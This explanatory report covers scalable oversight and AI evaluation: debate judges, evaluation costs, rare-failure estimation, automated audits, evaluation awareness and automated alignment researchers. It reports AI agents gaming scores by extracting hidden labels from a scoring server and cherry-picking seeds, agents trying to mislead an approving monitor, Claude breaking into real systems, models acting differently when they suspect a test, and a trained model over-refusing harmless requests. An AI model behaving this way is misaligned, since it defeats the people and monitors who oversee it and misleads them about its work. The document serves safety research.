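The critic could still exploit the judge. In early runs, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques that convinced the judge. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain subtle errors. In another experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic learned slowly, probably because of the judge, since the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately.

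### Debate with human judges

Debate has had some success with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser, which might argue for either side, changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, and 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from about 72% to 48%.

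The debaters in that study weren't trying to exploit people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing designed to anchor the reader. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. An equal shift towards the wrong side would reduce the 57.6% in Carro and colleagues' study to 49%, although the two studies used very different questions.

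The confidence interval is wide, from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and the study was too small to establish an effect for any single trick. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick may be weaker. But a debater trained to win would probably also keep the tricks that work.

A judge's expectations about the model can cause errors even without manipulation. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and access to a model they knew was usually right. The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers without any oversight. Seeing arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, but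 didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

More time and effort didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Those who also received research suggestions from the model scored 73%, compared with 74% for the rest. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

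Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. On factual questions, participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

### Why larger panels help so little

A developer can use cheap compute to run hundreds of AI judges and take a vote, but good models tend to make the same mistakes, so voting corrects fewer of them than it would if the mistakes were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, which was 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge and took three times as many model runs.

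Carro and colleagues found that going from three AI judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. When all seven judges were copies of one model, those with a correct minority view gave it up during discussion 16.5% of the time, while those with an incorrect minority view did so only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, judges gave up correct minority views 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Human panels did best by voting after the debate, with confident judges' votes weighted more heavily, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

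Adding a judge that makes different mistakes therefore helps more than adding another copy of the same judge. But to choose such a judge deliberately, a developer has to know which mistakes each candidate makes, and *SLMJury* points out that this information isn't available for new cases.

### Questions with known answers

To find a judge's systematic errors, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Mathematics and code have many such questions, but success there may not carry over to value judgements or open-ended research, where Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect.

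Testing human judges on other subjects is expensive. Experts had to write or verify the questions for Recchia and colleagues' second study, and the participants' basic pay alone came to about $89,000, enough to rent an H100 for about 27,000 hours at September 2026 prices.

Sandwiching, a design Cotra proposed in 2021, is one source of suitable questions. Non-experts use a model to answer questions that are too hard for them to answer alone, and researchers compare their answers with experts' answers. The design depends on experts who know more than the model, so it covers fewer subjects as models improve.

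## The cost of testing models

Researchers have to run a model before even a trusted judge can assess it. This used to cost little compared with training, because most tests were lists of questions that a model answered once. Many newer tests give the model tools and a long task, and it may work for hours before anyone can grade the result.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the published costs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on nine benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models. A run is one attempt at one task, so the average run cost $1.84. Putting one model through a single benchmark can cost far more:

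| Benchmark | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 machine-learning papers | about $9,500 |

On PaperBench, an attempt at one paper costs about $400 in model usage, plus $66 for a second model to grade it against a detailed rubric. Because many groups could not afford the full version, OpenAI also built one that skips running the code and costs less than half as much.

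These figures cover one attempt at each task, which is too few to measure an agent's reliability. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, performance can drop from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when an agent has to succeed on all eight attempts. If every task were equally hard for the agent, a 60% success rate would mean it succeeded on all eight only about 2% of the time. The agent must therefore be dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, and a single attempt at each can't show which tasks are which. Eight attempts at each task would cost roughly $320,000 for the leaderboard and more than $75,000 for one PaperBench evaluation.

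### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

HELM, a large set of fixed-question tests from 2022, cost about $100,000 to run on 30 models. Researchers later found that a hundredth or even a two-hundredth of the compute was enough to rank the models in nearly the same order. Another team cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because most of the differences between models come from a small subset of the questions, and a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help to rank them.

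The best published saving for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only tasks that agents have solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. Each remaining task still requires a long, expensive run, and its result varies between attempts. If an agent solves a task half the time, a tester learns little from a single attempt, so a tester who drops tasks has to repeat the others more often.

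When a test involves training a model, its cost can hardly be reduced. Evaluating one new network design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each. Safety teams have the same problem when they test a training method. Tice and colleagues, for example, could not afford to repeat their pretraining runs.

These savings are also less useful for safety than for leaderboards. A shortened benchmark preserves the ranking of models, but a safety team usually wants to know how often one model fails. Dropping the tasks that agents nearly always complete could hide rare failures on those tasks.

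Some of the spending is wasteful. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. Companies, academics and auditors also pay separately for much the same runs, because most of them publish only a final score. Hugging Face recommends publishing complete logs in a shared format, and estimates that reusing each expensive result once would save more than all the compression methods combined. Logs would also help people find faulty tests, such as the original airline tasks in τ-bench, where an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time.

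### What it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1.84 a run |
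|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $550,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $5.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $5.5 billion |

A popular model that handles a billion queries a day would still fail 1,000 times a day if it failed once in a million queries. Cheaper inference helps, but each tenfold fall in price only lets the tester rule out a failure rate ten times lower on the same budget.

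The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detected only 60% of them, the number of clean runs needed would rise from three million to five million. The runs also have to resemble real use, since a million clean runs on easy requests provide little evidence about difficult ones.

### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

A query that has produced only safe answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small chances to forecast how a model would behave on far more queries than they had tested. Their method has four steps:

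1. For each test query, they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p).
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. They extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the probability they expect for the worst of n queries.

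If the line holds, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this made-up example, it shrinks by a third each time:

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

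A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. According to the forecast, a million queries would probably include a query that draws a harmful answer in about 1 of 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been much further off. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

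The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. This fails when attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it. It also assumes that the test set is large enough for its ten worst queries to lie on the straight part of the curve. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because generating billions of queries to check longer ones would have been too expensive.

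Forecasts can be too low when the first assumption fails. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) forecast the highest risk score that eleven models would reach on toxic prompts from real conversations, and the forecast was too low for all eleven. One source of such errors is a rare kind of input missing from the test set. The paper proposes training models so that their worst scores follow a more predictable pattern, which would make forecasts more accurate but wouldn't supply the missing inputs.

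### Sampling from a less safe model

Another way to save runs is importance sampling. The tester makes an unsafe version of the model, which fails often, and corrects for the difference. The estimated failure rate of the real model is the average, over answers from the unsafe version, of:

(1 if the answer is harmful, otherwise 0) × P(answer from the real model)/P(answer from the unsafe version)

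For example, suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time and the real model gives those same answers once in 10,000 attempts. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 0.0002 of a failure. The average over all 500 is 0.0001, which matches the real model's rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimating probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. Ruling out such a rate by sampling the real model directly would take 30,000 runs without a failure.

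The estimate can be wrong when the unsafe version rarely produces one of the real model's types of failure. Suppose the real model fails in a second way once in 10,000 attempts, but the unsafe version does so only once in 100,000. The 500 samples will almost certainly miss this failure, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If one sample does include it, that sample counts as ten failures and makes the estimate about 100 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

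Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without using the unsafe version. They keep shifting sampling towards partial answers whose internal activations suggest a coming failure, but that signal can also miss some kinds of failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing methods are least reliable for the rarest events, where some estimates fall to zero.

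These methods cost much less than brute force because they can replace millions of runs with hundreds or thousands. But most need the model's weights, activations or token probabilities, which outside testers often cannot get for the strongest models.

### Automated audits

Developers also use models to look for failures that nobody has specified in advance. With Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools in a long conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. People still choose the situations and decide what counts as bad behaviour, but they no longer have to hold each conversation or read every transcript.

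A developer then has to choose which model to use to search for attacks, since a stronger model may write better attacks but a cheaper one can write many more for the same money. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between two Claude models on a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the better choice. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, they were right 79% of the time.

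Automated review can miss incidents, as an error at Anthropic showed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed some. Staff discovered the gap in August while preparing transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

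Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes each, one person would have needed about 380 working years to read them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the method works. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search. The first scan would also miss any misconduct that left no sign of internet access. If the auditor and the judge are versions of the model under test, they may also share its blind spots, much as panels of identical judges did in the debate experiments.

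### Days before release

Even a tester with enough money may not have enough time. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. If such a connection allowed 1,000 runs an hour, testers could do 120,000 runs in five days. If none failed, they could rule out a failure rate of one in 40,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take 125 days.

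Harder tests also take longer to build, and more money only partly speeds this up. EquiStamp, a testing company, considered making a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before the first run. EquiStamp would also have to bid against governments that want to use the vulnerabilities.

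Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a capable misaligned model could do harm before release. He made this argument just after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Earlier testing would give testers more time, but it would require companies to share unfinished models.

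### Access for outsiders

Companies have mostly given testers access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side", and attributed testers' short deadlines and usage limits to this dependence.

Outside evaluators' access to AI companies improved somewhat during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of their internal AI agents, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

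But evaluators with better access can't always share what they learn. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, particularly for a report on how AI speeds up AI research. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR was quite uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence.

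### Models that recognise a test

More runs, time and access are of limited help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines figures from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator inspected the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

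cheema objects that Anthropic reported almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A made-up audit shows why that matters. Suppose it contains 1,000 transcripts, of which 10 show misconduct and another 430 show awareness that influenced the model. If the aware transcripts are otherwise like the rest, leaving them out raises the rate of misconduct from 1% to 1.8%. But if the model would have misbehaved in all 430 had it not suspected a test, the rate is 44%. Running the same audit ten times would shrink the error bars but couldn't tell these cases apart.

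To measure how test awareness affects a model's behavior, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested and see what else changes. Interpretability tools can help by detecting awareness that the model doesn't mention. More realistic scenarios should also help, though they take longer to build. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

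Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. In the four incidents at Anthropic, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the tests incorrectly and Claude attacked real systems. Developers therefore need models that behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test, and Anthropic asks for this in Claude's constitution.

### How much confidence the evidence supports

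The August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that Anthropic's models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before the new access arrangements applied. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

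The reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight", so it can add only limited confidence. Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists in the report include that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

A claim that a model has limited capability depends on measuring capability well, and it gets harder to defend as models become more capable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automated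 research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A bigger testing budget would not settle whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, because there are no settled methods for measuring this (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

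Developing better methods takes time, and at least one leading company has decided it needs more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes the announcement, notes that Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work.

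Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The decision suggests that Anthropic was short of time and researchers for this work, as well as chips. But the delay comes before pretraining, so it doesn't by itself give outside testers more time with the finished model.

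## Using AI agents to do alignment research

AI agents can now do some of the work of devising alignment experiments, writing the code and interpreting the results. An AI company that is short of alignment researchers can therefore use more compute to make up part of the shortage. Until recently, people had to do all of this work, and more chips only let them run more experiments.

Researchers at Anthropic use the term "automated alignment researcher" (AAR) for an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments by itself. In 2026 they ran two large experiments to test what AARs can do when a computer can score the results.

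### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weaker model had half a billion parameters and the stronger one 4 billion. Both had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. On this kind of task, Burns and colleagues had usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models.

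Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with tools for training models and the code for earlier methods. The sandbox contained no correct labels. The agent could send predictions any number of times to a separate server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). The agents also shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 in compute and model usage, or $22 an hour.

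The agents probably cost about as much in total as the human researchers. At $150 an hour, the rate for experienced researchers in Anthropic's later experiment, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800. But 800 hours of human work at that rate would cost $120,000. The comparison also favours the agents because they could invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones.

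### Different starting points

Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that a second team of nine agents with no assigned directions made slower progress and ended with a lower score, though still almost three times the human score.

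The undirected agents soon converged on a few ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues tracked this by sorting the ideas into eleven families and calculating the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of agents working on each family. If nine agents each work on a different family, the entropy is 3.2 bits. If six switch to self-training and the other three stay in separate families, the entropy falls to 1.4 bits.

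More detailed instructions did not help. In development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. Without one, they tended to try an idea with little compute before committing to a full training run.

### A method the agents found

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, works out how far to trust each of the teacher's labels:

1. It asks the student, before any training, which answer is better. It uses several prompts and both orders of the answers, and combines the results into an initial opinion.
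2. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, using clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees. No correct labels are needed, because it looks for the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels given the student's opinions.
3. It combines the student's opinion and the teacher's label using Bayes' rule.
4. It trains the student on the resulting probabilities, then uses the trained student's opinions to update the estimates. It does this twice.

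Suppose the student thinks there is a 70% chance that answer A is better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the probability that A is better is:

(0.7 × 0.4)/(0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%

If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 21%. The method therefore overrides the teacher when it is unreliable and follows it when it is reliable. This depends on the student's own predictions being useful to begin with.

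### Transfer to other tasks and to production

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on judging mathematics solutions and computer code, allowing changes only to the methods' settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still about twice the human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

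A test on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues' technical account, the test used the Bayesian method, which had a PGR of 0.78, rather than the method that had reached 0.97. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports the result as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's summary also calls the tested method the most effective one.

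Much as with code, the method seems to have failed because the production model's initial opinions about the answers were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those opinions badly, since they had the model choose A or B without reasoning first. One failed attempt doesn't show that such methods can't work in production, but a high PGR on a pair of small models is weak evidence that they will.

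### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to find out which ones worked. They also grouped programs by the model that had written them, since some models were right more often.
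- Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built the next model on it.
- Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server. They changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the PGR went up.

Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was as low as around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same tricks.

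Testing on harder or unfamiliar questions did not always expose the shortcuts, because in mathematics and code the patterns that agents exploited also held in those questions. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat task for the main search and recommend testing any method on entirely new datasets.

### Reducing ten alignment failures

PGR measures how well a model learns from a weak teacher, which is only indirectly related to the behaviour that safety teams want to change. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked directly on ten failures that have public benchmarks: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

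For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent could train the model for about 30 minutes on one H200. The agents could not use benchmark data or text from a stronger model, so they could not train the small model to imitate Claude.

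The score was based on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues took the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and calculated what fraction of it the training had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is only 40%. If training closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the whole score is zero, so an agent can't win by doing extremely well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

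The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to a summary from Anthropic. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri's multi-turn audits, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

The check on side effects was fairly loose. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it significantly reduced scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, but the samples were so small that a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A developer would probably consider that a large loss to accept for a safer model.

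### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

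On deception, the best human method and the agents' best method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gave to a neutral question. The human method focused on prompts where the model had given in to pressure. The agents' method added pairs of otherwise identical examples, one containing a false statement and the other a true one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

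The human researchers had a serious handicap because they could not test and improve their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the side-effect check and scored above zero. A researcher who saw that result would normally change the method and try again, as the agents did about 150 times per failure.

Picking the best of 150 attempts also inflates the agents' score. If all 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. The unseen benchmarks and audits check for this, so the improvements are real, but the size of the agents' lead over people is uncertain. Anthropic's chart for deception compares 85% for the agents with 20% for people, but the human figure is an average of six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best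 human proposal.

The cost difference is more convincing. An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Renting an H200 full time at September 2026 prices would bring the agent's cost to about $8.60 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would use $960 of inference, less than the $1,200 cost of a researcher spending the full eight hours on one idea.

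Starting from human ideas also did not help the agents. Chen and colleagues got similar results from 30 runs that began with a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either, since the agents converged on similar methods within about 20 attempts. This seems to conflict with the first experiment, in which assigned directions helped. But Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind, and Chen and colleagues' agents all started by surveying the literature broadly, which may have supplied enough variety.

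### Cheating in 1,601 runs

Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor scan the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning. It found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some attempts included more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheating attempt ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported method.

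The true rate of reward hacking may be higher. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026), a study by Meta and university researchers, tested how well models find reward hacking in transcripts of AI research. A typical transcript had 264 commands, and only one was part of a hack. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls when a monitor misses hacks or raises false alarms.

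If Chen and colleagues' monitor had missed 35% of the cheating, the true rate would be 3.7%. This is only an illustration, because finding the exact command is harder than noticing that something in a run is wrong. Their agents also tended to state their intentions in their reasoning, and agents that hid them would be harder to catch.

### Training a Claude model

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

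The agent tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. Training on it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri audits of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the dataset as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

That comparison is too generous. Sonnet 5 optimised against the same audit that produced the final score, and 65% was its best result in more than 50 attempts. Anthropic's production training must cover many behaviours beyond these ten. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Still, a small dataset that an AI system designed in under three days fixed a good part of what the audit could measure.

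### What made these tasks suitable

Anthropic acknowledges that weak-to-strong supervision is "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective score. The tasks in the two experiments had other features that helped:

| | Weak-to-strong supervision | Ten alignment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Score | PGR, from a server with hidden labels | Geometric mean of three to five benchmarks |
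| Time to train one model | Less than two hours | About 30 minutes |
| Size of the trained model | 4 billion parameters | 2 to 7 billion parameters |
| Existing work to build on | Published methods, with code | Benchmarks and a survey of the literature |
| Room to improve | Best human-tuned PGR of 0.23 | Every benchmark had a baseline below 0.9 |

Because experiments were fast and cheap, agents could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas. With an automatic score, no expert had to spend time picking out the good ones. Neither advantage is available for research that nobody can score reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that agents doing such research will produce convincing work with undetected errors.

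The title of Chen and colleagues' paper reflects this limit. The August version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and refers only to "well-characterized" failures.

### Does designing evaluations become the bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Researchers would have to find data and metrics that agents can optimise without overfitting. In its summary, Anthropic says only that this shift "could" happen.

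Chen and colleagues' experiments provide good evidence for the claim. When a team of agents optimised a single prompt injection benchmark, it closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. Three teams each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods made almost no difference on average to benchmarks they had not optimised.

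More searching doesn't fix a weak evaluation. Chen and colleagues took methods from different points in the benchmark ranking and audited them for deception on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. Searching beyond the mid-ranked method kept raising the benchmark score but brought no measurable benefit in the audit. Results for prompt injection were similar, with most of the benefit coming by the middle of the ranking.

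Evaluations also need to measure what a method makes worse. In a separate run, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten safety problems at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version scored 48 points, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed all their checks scored 22.

Agents may eventually design evaluations too, but Li and colleagues found that agents still need a lot of help. The researchers asked Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks for AI research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the benchmark that Muse Spark built alone, so it was too easy to be useful.

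Opus 5's score fell to 83 when a person gave a one-sentence instruction to test whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' objections, and to 66 with a detailed specification and a selection of source material. Detailed help made less difference on another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, where it reduced the score from 91 to 84. In one of the study's runs, an AI reviewer found that the agent had left answers in files that the test-taker could read.

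Human guidance therefore added nothing measurable when Chen and colleagues' agents already had a score to optimise, but helped substantially when Li and colleagues' agent had to create one. We would expect this if evaluation design were what limits the research. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different models. Li and colleagues' benchmarks also tested research skills rather than alignment, and their result without human help comes from a single run.

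Good evaluations depend on human work that is easy to overlook. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's responses to check that the labels were right and that the test elicited the intended behaviour. A set of four to six benchmarks therefore requires reading 200 to 300 items for each failure. Other researchers had already spent far longer creating the benchmarks.

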